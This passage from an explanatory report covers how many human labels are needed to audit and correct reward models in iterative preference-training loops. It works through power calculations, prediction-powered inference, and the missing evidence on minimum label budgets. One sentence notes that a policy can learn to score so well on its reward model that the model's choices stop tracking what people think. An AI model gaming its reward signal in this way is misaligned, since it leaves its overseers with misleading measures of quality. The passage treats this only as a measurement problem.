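The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With p_1 = 0.75 and p_2 = 0.70, the bracketed term is 0.3975 and n is about 1,250.

| Fall in agreement | Labelled pairs at each check |
|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 326 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,248 |
| 75% to 73% | 7,547 |

This kind of audit needs more than the 1,000 labels a round that Wolf and colleagues used for retraining. If the developer already knows the starting agreement precisely from a large test set, the later check needs only about 660 pairs. If the developer checks after each of ten rounds, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten checks keeps that chance at or below 5% but raises the sample to about 2,120 pairs per check.

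Collecting one label on each of many pairs is usually better than collecting several labels on each of a few. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result showing this for large budgets, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

Agreement can fall even when the policy is improving, because better answers can be harder to tell apart, as in Anthropic's weekly loop. A more direct audit is to have people compare the new policy with an older one. Distinguishing a win rate of 45% from an even split takes about 785 comparisons, and distinguishing 47.5% takes about 3,140. Changes this small are realistic, since the gains that people saw between versions in *CharacterFlywheel* were no larger.

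### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

The reward model can judge millions of comparisons between two policies, but its errors don't average out. Suppose people are evenly split between the policies, and the reward model agrees with 85% of their votes for the new one and 65% of their votes for the old one. It is right 75% of the time, yet it gives the new policy a win rate of 60% instead of 50%. More model labels would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for this bias in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

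Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct it. The model labels a large set of N pairs. People and the model both label a small random set of n pairs. Writing Y for the human label and f for the model's, each 1 if the new policy wins and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

win rate = average of f over the N pairs + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

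In the example, the first average is about 60% and the second about −10 points, which gives the correct 50%. The correction works for any model, however biased, and the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

With a large N, almost all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. The method saves labels only if the differences between people's choices and the model's vary less than people's choices do. In the example, the variance of the differences is 0.24 and the variance of people's choices is 0.25, so the plain method needs only 4% fewer human labels.

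A later version multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, so that a mediocre model counts for less:

win rate = average of Y + λ · (average of f over the N pairs − average of f over the n pairs)

With the best λ, about 0.52 here, the saving rises to 26%. As a rule of thumb, Chen, Guo and Li find that the share of labels saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. When people are evenly split and the model errs equally often in both directions, R² is (2 · accuracy − 1)². Applied to the audit that needed 3,140 human comparisons, this gives:

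| Model's agreement with people | Human labels saved | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 3,010 |
| 68.3% | 13% | 2,720 |
| 75% | 25% | 2,360 |
| 90% | 64% | 1,130 |

The 68.3% figure comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people that often on a set of chatbot comparisons. At that level, prediction-powered inference mostly protects against bias and saves little labour. The saving may also shrink as a loop goes on. If the policy learns to score so well on its reward model that the new answer almost always wins, the reward model's choices no longer vary with what people think. An independent judge would then be more useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, when several judges are available, using human labels to calibrate all of them is usually better than using the labels to find the most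 accurate few.

The correction also needs a random sample, which conflicts with the advice to label uncertain or high-scoring pairs. A developer can keep separate sets for training and auditing, or pick pairs at random with known probabilities, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes. Uncertain pairs get a higher chance of selection, and the estimate gives them correspondingly less weight. Either way, the reward model shouldn't train on audit labels before the audit, or it will look more accurate than it is.

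### No measured minimum

None of these studies measures how few labels from real people are enough to keep a loop working over many rounds. The simulations all used stand-ins for people. Anthropic and Meta used real people and reported how many labels they collected, but not whether fewer would have been enough. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, which started from a few thousand human examples, was too short to answer the question.

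The number of human judgements needed is an obvious obstacle to comparing label budgets. Suppose a researcher compared four budgets over ten rounds and had people check each policy against its starting point, with enough comparisons to detect a win rate of 45%. The checks would take about 31,400 judgements, not counting labels for training. Current practice is far from that scale. For example, in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which aims to reduce labelling, four people judged 250 pairs of answers to check the automated results. The paper estimates that having people repeat its whole evaluation would take about 20,000 judgements, which it did not attempt.
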